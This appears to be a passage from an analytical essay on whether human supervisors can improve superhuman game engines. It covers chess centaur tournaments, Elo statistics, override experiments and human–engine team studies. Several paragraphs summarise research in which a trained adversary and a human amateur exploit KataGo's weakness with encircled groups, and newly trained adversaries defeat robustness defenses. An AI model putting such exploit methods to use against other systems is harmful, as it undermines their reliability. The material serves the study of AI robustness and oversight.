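| The queen | Blitz | Close to an international master's, about 2400 |

The estimates for knights are based on a few classical games, supplemented by experience from faster ones. If the estimates are right, Carlsen would score about 76% in classical games with an extra knight and 91% with an extra rook. So the best players can still beat Leela with an extra knight if they have time to think, though they would have almost no chance without the knight.

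These results come from engines specialized to beat people. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the project first used Leela with a setting called contempt, which makes it avoid simplifying into equal positions. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, reportedly against a program that imitates human players, and these networks were much stronger. Such a network learns to create positions where people tend to make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to worsen its position further, for instance by giving up more pawns, to create winning chances. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to a rock-paper-scissors player who gives up a safe random strategy to exploit an opponent's habits.

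Even a grandmaster supervising Leela's handicap play could therefore correctly judge a pawn sacrifice to be unsound and still reduce Leela's chances by replacing it with a sounder move, because the sacrifice was meant for a fallible opponent. Cosmobobak draws a similar distinction between never making a theoretical mistake and choosing whatever scores best against the opponent at hand, and estimates that the two styles would probably be thousands of Elo points apart in games against Stockfish.

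### A person's contribution in points and in computing time

To measure what a person adds to an engine, researchers can have the engine with the person play many games against the same engine alone. If the team's average score is s, the person's contribution is

gain in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A team that scores 52% has gained 14 points, and one that scores 48% has lost 14.

Whether 14 points are worth having depends on what else would produce them. An engine usually plays better with more time, so the gain also has a price in computing. If doubling the engine's time adds g points, then

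equivalent increase in computing time = 2^(gain / g)

If doubling the computing time adds 50 rating points (g = 50), a person who adds ten points helps as much as 15% more computing time, and a person who adds 50 helps as much as twice the time. The tests used to estimate g have to use the same engine at similar speeds, since draws tend to shrink g as games get longer. If g is small, matching even a modest human contribution would take much more computing power.

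If the person takes three minutes over a move, the opposing engine should also get three minutes to keep the match fair. Otherwise the team could win because its engine kept calculating while the person was thinking. The engine's version matters for the same reason. Stockfish 17 finds moves of about the same quality as Stockfish 14 at least six times faster, so a person who improves an old engine's play may add less than a free upgrade to a newer version would.

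Making an engine show alternative moves weakens its play. By default, Stockfish searches for one best move, and it has to divide its effort if a person wants several to choose from. *Useful data*, a page in Stockfish's documentation, lists the loss for Stockfish 15.1 in games of one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move as 97 rating points when it shows two moves, 157 for three and 235 for five. At least at that speed, a supervisor choosing between two moves therefore has to gain almost 100 points through good choices just to match the engine playing alone. A second computer could produce the list without slowing the first, but a fair opponent would then get a second computer too.

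### How many games it takes to detect a gain

A gain of ten points raises the expected score from 0.500 to 0.514. To see such a small difference, a researcher needs enough games for luck to average out. In Pohl's tests of recent versions of Stockfish, about 64% of games are draws. Between evenly matched sides, the standard deviation of a single result (its typical distance from the average) is then

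0.5 × √(1 − 0.64) = 0.3

For a measured gain of ten points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the number of games must be about

(1.96 × 0.3 / 0.0144)² ≈ 1,700

A match of 1,700 games has only an even chance of detecting a true gain of ten rating points, because the measured gain will fall short of ten about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 3,400 games.

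| True gain in Elo points | Expected score | Games for an even chance of detecting it | Games for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.507 | 6,700 | 13,600 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 0.529 | 420 | 850 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 70 | 140 |

Pohl's computer plays 3,000 games between two engines in five days, but a grandmaster playing two long games every day would need more than two years to play 1,700. In a 20-game match, a person would have to add more than 90 rating points to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, so a short match that ends in a tie is weak evidence that the person contributed nothing.

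When more games are drawn, results vary less, so it takes fewer games to detect a given gain in rating points, but that gain is harder to achieve. With 64% draws, a team that is ten points stronger wins about 1.2 games for every loss. Some top engines draw almost 90% of their games in CCRL's blitz tests, and at that rate the team would have to win about 1.8 for every loss. A person who prevents one loss in five could therefore appear to add a lot or very little, depending on how often the engine already draws.

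### What a large gap does not rule out

A supervisor who rarely steps in may still be able to improve the play of an engine rated a thousand points higher, because a rating averages over every position in every game. Imagine two engines with the same rating. The first makes small mistakes in many positions, all too subtle for any grandmaster to notice. The second plays perfectly except in one kind of position that every club player understands. A grandmaster can help only the second, yet the rating gap is the same for both. Ratings also don't show whether the person and the engine make mistakes in the same positions.

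KataGo resembles the second engine in that it has trouble with encircled groups. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, who trained the adversary that exploits this flaw, found that human amateurs could easily beat it. Elo ratings cannot describe these results because they rank all players in a single order. A score of 97% against KataGo would place the adversary some 600 points above it, but the adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo in ordinary play.

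Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who learned the attack, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play. The attack also won some games against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so a second engine might have checked KataGo less reliably than Pelrine did, despite being much better at Go.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested the extra training positions that KataGo's developer had added, along with two defenses that were more thorough. In one, the researchers alternated several times between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer. Some of the defenses held up against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, and most of the reliable new attacks again involved surrounded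 rings of stones.

Suppose the flaw makes KataGo lose one in a thousand ordinary games against opponents of its own strength, and a supervisor who knows about it would turn all of those losses into wins. KataGo's expected score would rise from 0.500 to 0.501, a gain of 0.7 Elo points. Because Go games are almost never drawn, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and a researcher would need nearly a million games to detect the supervisor's contribution. Against an opponent who deliberately seeks positions that expose the flaw, the same supervisor might prevent most of the losses, and a few dozen games would be enough to detect the difference.

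## Experiments that change single moves in chess

If a grandmaster corrects an engine only once every few games, the luck in all the other moves hides the effect on the score. A researcher can remove most of that luck by testing only the moves that the grandmaster would change:

1. The engine plays a set of games against an opponent of its own strength.
2. The expert goes through the games and writes down each move they would have replaced, along with the replacement.
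3. From each of these positions, one strong player finishes the game many times after the engine's move and equally often after the expert's move.
4. The researcher subtracts one average result from the other, and then averages the differences over all the expert's overrides.

In symbols, the effect of an override in position s is

effect = Q(s, expert's move) − Q(s, engine's move)

where Q(s, a) is the average final score, from 0 to 1, when move a is played in position s and the chosen player finishes the game.

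If an expert finds one override every five games, and each raises the expected score by 0.05 on average, the gain is 0.01 per game, or seven Elo points. With the draw rate in Pohl's engine tests, a match would need about 3,500 games for an even chance of detecting this gain. Testing the overrides individually would need about 37 of them for the same chance, if their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a computer finishes each game 100 times from the expert's move and 100 times from the engine's. The expert could find these overrides by reviewing fewer than 200 games, and the computer would play the 7,400 continuations.

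### Choices that decide the result

The expert should choose the positions, because a supervisor's job is largely deciding when to step in. A researcher who gave Go players only positions with encircled groups would find KataGo easy to correct, but would learn little about how often it needs correcting. Asking experts for a move in every position is also a problem, because it forces them into overrides they would never have made.

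The result also depends on who judges the moves. The quickest method is to have the engine evaluate both moves, but it chose its own move because it rated that move highest, so the expert's move can hardly win unless the engine gets more time. Playing the games to the end gives real results, but an error that both sides share can still distort them. For example, if an amateur spends a move saving KataGo's encircled group and KataGo then plays both sides, the opponent probably won't attack the group anyway, so the amateur's move will look wasted. A different kind of engine, or an opponent trained to exploit the flaw, would give a fairer test.

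Whoever would finish the games in practice should also finish them in the experiment. A sacrifice that works only if ten exact moves follow may be excellent for an engine but terrible for a person. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that, for this reason, engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. A strong engine should finish the games if the expert means to correct only one move, but if the expert will keep stepping in, the continuations need to include those later overrides.

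Finally, the expert has to commit to each override before seeing any results, and the researcher has to count every override. Otherwise the expert can drop the bad ones. An expert who normally sees the engine's evaluations at work can also see them in the test, as long as the continuations stay hidden.

Nobody appears to have run a large trial of this kind with human masters. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorted 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found human–AI collaboration among the less explored topics. The closest experiments use a program in place of the person, or have a strong engine correct a weak one.

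### A simulated person and an engine

Shoresh and Loewenstein (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2025) paired Leela with Maia, a chess program. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020) trained Maia on human games to predict the moves of players at a given strength. The version in this experiment imitates players rated 1900, who are strong but below master level, and matches human moves more than half the time.

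In each position, Maia and Leela both proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played it. If they disagreed, a manager had to choose one of the two. Both programs played without searching ahead, which makes Leela far weaker than usual. The researchers picked a Leela network about as strong as Maia. The opponent was an older version of Stockfish with its search cut to the minimum. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both colors from 500 opening positions.

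| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a newer Stockfish as manager, minimal search | 0.48 |
| Team, with the same Stockfish as manager, best result with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Team, with a trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team, with an oracle as manager | 0.80 |

All of these teams played better than either Maia or Leela alone, while a team whose manager chose at random scored between the two. By the Elo formula, the team with the trained manager was about 100 points stronger than Maia alone.

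Making Stockfish better at evaluating moves hardly helped the team. At its deepest search, Stockfish would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but as manager it raised the team's score to only about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest a "curse of knowledge" as the reason. Stockfish evaluates a move as if it will play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela have to play it. Stockfish may therefore overrate moves that need an accurate follow-up.

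The trained manager learned through a procedure very close to the single-move test. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played out the game after each proposed move, with the current manager making the team's later choices, and trained the next manager on the results. The manager saw the board but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner tends to do better in which kind of position. It also trained against the same opponent it later faced, which may explain part of its advantage.

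The researchers looked for a rule behind its choices of partner that a person could use. It chose Maia somewhat more often later in the game and when the opponent had fewer pieces or possible attacks, but all these differences were small. A simple weighted formula trained on these features chose the same partner every time. A deep neural network given the same features did achieve synergy, with a score of 0.47, which suggests that the features were useful only in complicated combinations.

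This first team is little evidence that a weaker partner can improve a stronger one, because the two were nearly equal and Maia, the humanlike partner, was slightly better. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore kept Maia but replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone still scored about 0.5. With the smallest gap between the partners, the team beat Leela alone under either Stockfish or a trained manager. This time Stockfish was the better manager, which weakens the paper's suggestion that knowing the partners matters more than chess expertise. With the two larger gaps, neither manager achieved synergy.

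The oracle achieved substantial gains even in the most unequal team. It rarely chose Maia's moves, which suggests that Maia, the weaker partner, had a few valuable moves to contribute that the other managers couldn't identify.

### Why the oracle overstates what a person could do

The oracle in this experiment has a copy of the opponent's program. Whenever Maia and Leela disagree on a move, the oracle plays out one game after each choice, with the stronger partner continuing against that program, and picks the move that led to the better result. A human manager can judge which move is sounder but, unlike the oracle, cannot know what mistake the opponent will make 20 moves later.

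If the two proposed moves each lead to a win half the time and a loss half the time, depending on the opponent's later mistakes, even a perfect judge of chess gains nothing by choosing between them. An oracle that sees both results in advance wins whenever at least one of them is a win. If the results are independent, it scores 75% instead of 50%, and it gets another chance at the next disagreement.

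Some of the oracle's score of 0.80 may therefore come from knowing how the opponent's luck will turn out, and the experiment does not show how much. Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that such a manager would not be allowed in a real game. They treat its score as a lower bound on what the team could achieve with perfect management, which is reasonable if perfect management includes simulating the opponent. A human manager's limit could be much lower. To estimate that limit, a researcher could play out each move many times against an opponent whose replies vary, so that the manager must choose by the average result.

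No people took part either. Maia shares some human habits, such as favoring captures and checks, but it chooses moves by something like first impressions. A master with ten minutes to think could find moves that Maia would miss, and could examine Leela's suggestion before rejecting it.

### How unevenly moves matter

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, reversed the roles to study cheating. Two copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500 played each other, and a version set to 3190 could choose a few of White's moves. Each average score in the table comes from a million games. Without help, White scored 0.515.

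| Moves from the strong engine | At random times | When the gain passes a fixed threshold | When waiting looks no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

Under the threshold rule, the strong engine steps in once its move promises to raise the expected score by a set amount, which is about 0.2 when it has only one move to give. The more successful rule also considers what may come later:

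step in if gain now ≥ expected best gain from waiting + margin

Here the gain is again the difference in outcome between making the strong move and making the weak one, with the two weak players finishing the game in both cases. Keren estimated this gain from stored games and tuned the margin by trial and error.

Five moves at random times added 0.07 to White's score, an average of 0.014 each. One well-timed move added 0.19, which is more than 13 times that average and worth about 140 Elo points. The results of these games depended mostly on a few moves.

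Keren also measured how much a little foresight helps. In one version, the game split into two branches when the helper was about to step in. The helper used its move immediately in one branch and waited for the next opportunity in the other, and only the better result counted. This raised the score from 0.705 to 0.743 without making the helper better at chess. The oracle that managed Maia and Leela had a similar advantage at every disagreement.

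These results are partly encouraging for someone supervising a strong engine, because even very rare interventions could make a noticeable difference. But a wrong override at a critical moment could do just as much harm. Keren's helper was also almost 1,700 points stronger than the player it helped, and it used that strength to recognize the critical moments. A grandmaster would have to recognize them in the games of a much stronger engine. The engine would also make far fewer large mistakes than a player rated 1500, so the grandmaster would have less to correct.

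These scores may overstate even the benefit to human cheats, because weakened Stockfish turned good positions into wins more reliably than people did in real games. Keren proposes subtracting about 0.08 from the scores to allow for this.

### When the weaker partner has to play on

The best move for a team can differ from the best move for its strongest member. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict both what a player of a given rating would do and how the game would end. If the model can correct only one of the player's moves, it should choose the move a that maximizes

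Q_H(s, a)

where H is the human player who will finish the game. Stockfish's recommendation instead assumes nearly perfect play afterwards. In simulations, the model's corrections helped players at every skill level more than Stockfish's did when corrections were few. In an experiment with 20 people and 600 games, they significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and did as well as Stockfish's for high-skill players.

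In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines to play alongside a weaker partner. They tested the engines in two team versions of chess. The weak partner on both sides was a Maia engine that imitates players rated 1100. In tag team, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. In hand and brain, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type.

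One of the new engines picked the move with the best expected result, given who might make the next two moves. In tag team, it and its Maia partner scored 66.5% against Leela and another Maia, but it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another engine, which combined Maia's predictions with a search of possible continuations, scored about 60% at hand and brain but 0.5% against Leela alone.

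The tag-team engine played slightly weaker moves than Leela in order to help its partner, Maia, play better ones. The engine's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Maia lost an average of 3.37 points per move when paired with the tag-team engine, compared with 4.21 when paired with Leela. The engine did this partly by leaving Maia in positions that were easier to play and partly by setting traps for the weak player on the other side.

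It is uncertain how well this would work with people. Hamade and colleagues paired the tag-team engine with 23 versions of Maia, each imitating a particular person. It beat the team led by Leela with 18 of them, but its median score fell to 53.3%. Engines designed for Maia failed altogether when paired with a weakened Stockfish, even though it was about as strong as Maia.

These experiments show that a strong engine's solo rating poorly predicts how well it plays when a weaker partner makes some of the moves. A test of human overrides could mislead for the same reason if it let the engine finish every game alone even though the person would keep stepping in during real use. The experiments compare one mixed team with another, so they do not show that the weak partner contributed anything.

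### When players trust an engine teammate

Whether a person's overrides help also depends on how the person decides when to trust the engine. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 21 chess club members rated from 400 to 2200. The players played hand and brain with a Maia set to 1500. In this game, the brain names a type of piece and the hand chooses a move with that type of piece. The players could choose either role on every turn, and Maia took the other. The researchers did not tell them how strong Maia was.

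Over 1,167 moves, the players chose the hand role slightly more often than the brain and switched roles 405 times. In interviews, many described the hand as a way to narrow down a confusing position. They chose the brain when they had a valuable piece to protect or wanted to limit the damage Maia could do. The players' average trust in Maia was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

A few moves could change a player's opinion of Maia. One player attributed their strategy of restricting Maia to an early move that had lost a knight. Another couldn't tell how good Maia's moves were but kept relying on it because it might see further ahead. A third became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. Some players tested Maia more systematically by giving it decisions with an obvious answer, such as whether to move a piece that was under attack.

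It is unclear whether players switched roles more often in critical positions. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, an early account of the project, Yang reported that the first eight players switched more often in complex positions. In the study of 21 players, the researchers measured how critical each position was before the player chose a role and found no significant difference between turns with and without a switch.

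Moves after a switch lost an average of 79 hundredths of a pawn by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 60 when the player kept the same role. Switching may have caused some of this difference, since players described the effort of thinking about both the position and their teammate. But players may also have switched when they were already confused and likely to play badly in either role. An experiment that assigned switches at random could separate the two explanations.

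The study had no games by the players alone or by Maia alone, so it cannot show whether the teams achieved synergy. Maia was also weaker than some of its teammates and made mistakes they could recognize. A person supervising a top engine would see very few mistakes that obvious, and so would have much less evidence for deciding when to override it.

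## Matches and tournaments between human-engine teams and engines alone

Nobody has run a large trial of masters' corrections to single moves, but people have played whole games with help from engines since 1998, often for prize money. Chess players use the word "centaur" for a team of a person and one or more engines in which the person makes the final choice. Centaurs have played against engines alone in several tournaments, but hardly any of these events gave both sides the same computers and preparation, so it is hard to tell from the results how much the people added.

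### León and the first freestyle tournaments

Kasparov came up with the idea of pairing players with engines after his loss to Deep Blue. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a PC with the engine Fritz 5 and a large database of past games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. Kasparov explained in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

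The match was between two human-engine teams with equal equipment. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either player improved on Fritz's moves. It suggests that an engine narrows the gap between two strong players, but ten games are little evidence for that.

From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments in what became known as freestyle chess. Anyone could enter, and entrants could use any number of helpers, engines and computers, or let an engine play by itself. According to Kasparov, human-engine teams dominated even the strongest engines in the first event, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the event, finishing ahead of grandmasters with better machines. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had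 beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

This is a lot to conclude from one tournament. The amateurs may have been better at directing their engines, but they also had three computers, and no engine played alone on the same three machines. Winning a big open tournament also usually takes some luck. Hydra did better in the second event, in 2006, when Zorchamp, an entry from the United Arab Emirates that used Hydra, won. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, won two of the other six events and could presumably use versions of Rybka that his opponents didn't have.

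In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Arno Nickel (2014), a correspondence chess grandmaster who has directed freestyle tournaments, answers "yes, but..." to the question of whether centaurs were better than engines in these years. Centaurs had better results overall, although engines had some spectacular successes and drew many games, especially with White. The centaurs' lead was larger in events where everyone plays everyone than in open tournaments that announce pairings at short notice. Nickel attributes this to preparation, since a team with time to study its next opponent can choose an opening that the opponent's engine handles badly.

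This kind of preparation is a human contribution, but a person can do it before the game and store the moves in the engine's opening book, the list of moves that an engine plays without calculating. With a well-prepared book, an engine playing alone might do as well as a human-engine team.

### The quality of the moves

Results depend on opponents and luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan examined players' moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He used Stockfish 4, released five years after the last of the eight freestyle tournaments, to check the moves of 850 freestyle performances and 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. About half of the engine performances came from computer tournaments and half from matches run by the testing group CEGT. He recorded how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move and how much the player's moves worsened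 the position on average, by Stockfish's evaluation.

If freestyle entries and engines had played equally well, each group should have filled about half of the top places. Ranked by agreement with Stockfish, freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by average error, they took slightly less than half. The engines' result on error came from the CEGT matches, which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas the freestyle games allowed 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. The extra time may explain why the engines did better on error, while the freestyle teams may have gained from faster computers or more of them.

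Agreement with the judge's first choice and average error can rank players differently because agreement ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose a human-engine team plays the judge's first choice in 70% of positions and loses an average of 0.10 pawns in the rest, while an engine plays it in 60% and loses an average of 0.05 pawns in the rest. The team has higher agreement, but it loses an average of 0.030 pawns per move overall, compared with 0.020 for the engine. A person who usually follows good advice but occasionally overrides it with a worse move would produce this pattern.

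Agreement also depends on how similar the player is to the judge. A team that consults three engines and plays the majority choice will probably match a fourth engine more often than any one of the three would, even if the person only counts the votes. Regan's earlier study had a related problem, because it used Rybka 3 as the judge and many of the freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. He therefore repeated the work with Stockfish.

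Using a different engine as the judge does not help with human moves that every engine underrates, which count as errors even if they are better than Stockfish's choice. In this study, Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. Regan argues that a quick judge can still measure the overall quality of play, much as a net can be used to compare the density of particles in two lakes even if most particles slip through. That seems reasonable for a player's average, but this judge is most likely to be wrong about the rare moves on which a person saw further than an engine.

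### The tournaments of 2014 and 2017

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 is the best-documented contest between centaurs and engines. Thirty invited entrants played each other once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could choose to play as a centaur or to leave an engine playing automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, two always used an engine, and the rest did some of each. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and unattended engines:

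| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaurs' wins, draws and losses | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, several versions | 48 | 14, 26, 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4, 22, 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5, 8, 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1, 3, 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24, 59, 13 | 56% |

The centaurs were about 40 rating points stronger by the Elo formula. But they had White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. With equal numbers of each color, they would have scored about 54%, a lead of about 30 points. If the two sides were equally strong, luck would still give one of them a lead at least that large in about one such match in eight, so 96 games were too few to establish that the centaurs were stronger.

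Hardware also varied. Most entrants ran two PCs, typically with four to six processor cores each, while others had machines with up to 24 cores. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine, Cryptic, on computers with two powerful server processors each. The centaurs broke even against Cryptic. Their whole lead came from the other 66 games, many of them against engines left running by operators who were busy that evening. Centaurs may have had nothing to add to an engine on first-class hardware, but Cryptic may also have been better than the other engines.

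The centaurs had White in 20 of their 24 wins. Nickel concludes that their strength lay mainly in exploiting an advantage from the opening and almost disappeared when they did not get one. He also lists things a person can do later in the game, such as comparing engines' analyses when they differ, deciding how long to think, and making an engine search a critical line more deeply, but these take time. An unattended engine moves as soon as it is ready, keeps calculating while its opponent thinks, and never enters the wrong move.

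A game from the ninth round shows how a person can help an engine and how that help can fail. Erdogan Günes, playing Black as a centaur, could have won with a queen check on move 34. His engines evaluated the position as a draw, and he trusted them and chose a line that led to an equal endgame. In later tests on a four-core computer, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish evaluated the position as a probable win after about half a minute. A person who suspected that the check was strong could therefore have confirmed it about six times faster than Stockfish would have found it. Günes had three and a half minutes for the move but didn't test the check. During that time, his opponent saw the check come up in the analysis of another engine, Komodo.

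Anson Williams of England and his helpers won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of the next team, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Since human-engine teams made up about five-sixths of the field, one of them would probably have won even if people had made no difference.

In 2017, however, an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes. The best centaur, the German entry Thomas A. Anderson, came third. The centaurs' advantage may well have been gone by then, and this result is sometimes taken as its end. But freestyle players bring their own computers, so we can't tell from one finishing order whether Zor won because no human interfered with it or because it had better hardware.

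### Two grandmasters with an old engine

In summer 2014, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson organized two matches to test whether a grandmaster could make up for using a weaker engine. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) describes the first. Daniel Naroditsky played with a 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3050, against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. Each side had 45 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, and Stockfish had no opening book. Naroditsky lost three games and drew the fourth.

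He blamed both Rybka and himself. In the first game he foresaw an attack by Stockfish's pawns that Rybka missed entirely. But he also steered the game into complicated tactics, where Rybka, as the weaker engine, could help him least.

Klein (2014), in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, reports the second match, in which Hikaru Nakamura drew one game with Rybka's help and lost the other. The loss followed a pawn move on move 115 of a position that he seemed to have closed off completely. Nakamura explained that he had opened it because Rybka showed White preparing a breakthrough. In this case the person followed the engine's advice, and the advice was probably bad. (He then played two games without Rybka but with an extra pawn, and again scored half a point.)

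A gap of 240 rating points gives the weaker side an expected score of 0.20 per game, or 1.2 points in six games. The two grandmasters scored one point in six, or 0.17 per game. Taken literally, this means that they made Rybka about 40 Elo points worse. But six games cannot support any such conclusion. The table shows how likely a score of exactly one point would have been under three assumptions, if the weaker side can draw but never win:

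| Effect of the grandmasters on Rybka's strength | Expected points in six games | Chance of exactly one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Elo points worse | 0.7 | 29% |
| None | 1.2 | 31% |
| 100 Elo points better | 1.9 | 12% |

The result is almost equally likely whether the grandmasters did considerable harm or had no effect. It is slight evidence against a large benefit, but even that inference depends on the speed of the computers. In Nakamura's match, Stockfish ran on an eight-core Mac Pro and Rybka on a MacBook from 2008. If the slower computer reduced Rybka's strength to 100 points below its official rating, the expected score for Rybka alone would have been only 0.7 points from six games, and the same result would suggest that the grandmasters had helped.

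The organizers could easily have removed this uncertainty by having Rybka play a few hundred games alone on the same MacBook against the same Stockfish. The matches also did not directly test whether people can improve the best engine. A grandmaster might well catch some of a 2008 engine's mistakes but none of Stockfish 5's, and still lose to Stockfish 5.

### Which people make good centaurs

If people improve an engine's play through their knowledge of chess, stronger players should make stronger centaurs. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this by following the same 112 players across ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, people choose and tune an engine beforehand but do not intervene in its games. The main analysis covered 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine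 games.

In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher than another (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a very small one on losing. The rating of the player's engine didn't predict results either, perhaps because almost everyone could get one of the best engines. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

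Players' earlier results in the same format did predict how they would do. A player one standard deviation better by this measure was about eight percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and about eight points less likely to lose an engine game. Krakowski and colleagues interpret this as a separate skill in working with machines. Of the 12 tournament winners whose careers they could trace, ten had studied computer science or a related subject. Only six had an official chess rating, and those ratings averaged 1,994, well below master level.

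These findings support part of Kasparov's conclusion from the amateurs' win, since chess expertise mattered less than he and others had expected. It is less certain that the analysis measured a new skill, because it controlled for team size, experience and, in some tests, the engine, but not for hardware. A player who has a fast computer or a carefully built opening book one year will usually still have it the next, and would look consistently talented by this measure.

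The study also compared centaurs with other centaurs. Differences in their results show that some operators get more out of an engine than others do, but not that even the best operator improves on the engine playing alone. The worst operators may have made the engine's play worse, and the best may only have avoided doing so.

### How long centaurs stayed ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, though by then he thought the centaurs' advantage was becoming hard to see. Kasparov still expected in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator would beat the strongest engines.

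*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the writer Gwern called it irresponsible to reassure workers with the example of human-engine chess teams, known as centaurs. Gwern estimated that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, and would have been shorter if companies had kept researching computer chess after Deep Blue. For Go, Gwern's estimate was a year at most, and only if champions could have spotted errors like the one that lost AlphaGo a game against Lee Sedol. When a commenter objected to generalizing from board games to all human work, Gwern replied that it was Cowen and Kasparov who had done so.

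Cowen has since largely conceded the point about chess. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that people in these teams usually decided which engine to follow when two disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgment, and that engines became too strong for this to make sense. He cites a DeepMind program that combines up to ten systems with different styles and plays better than AlphaZero, DeepMind's original chess program, does alone. Different engines still complement each other, but a program now chooses between them, much as the trained manager did for the simulated team of Maia and Leela.

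Gwern's estimate fits the tournament record reasonably well, with human-engine teams ahead in 2005, perhaps slightly ahead in 2014 and behind in 2017. The record is weaker evidence for Gwern's further claim that people became a liability. A person who never overrides the engine does no harm except by using up time, so the claim depends on how often people overrode the engine when they shouldn't have, and nobody counted those cases.

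### Correspondence chess

Many people still play chess with the help of engines in correspondence tournaments, where they have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines but requires players to decide their own moves. If people can improve an engine's play when given enough time, the improvement should show in the results of these tournaments.

Decisive games have nearly disappeared from the ICCF's world championship finals. The figures for the 32nd final come from the results table in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). Those for the next two finals come from *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) and Tani's 2026 report.

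| Final | Started | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 119 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd | November 2022 | 136 | 126 | 10, all because a player died |
| 34th | December 2024 | 54% by August 2026 | All | None |

Even the wins in the 32nd final are weak evidence of who played better. A participant in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of the last-placed player's 13 losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were equal. Jon Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws, but one win was against this last-placed player and the other came from a clerical error. In the 33rd final, ten players shared the title because each drew every game except the one against the player who died.

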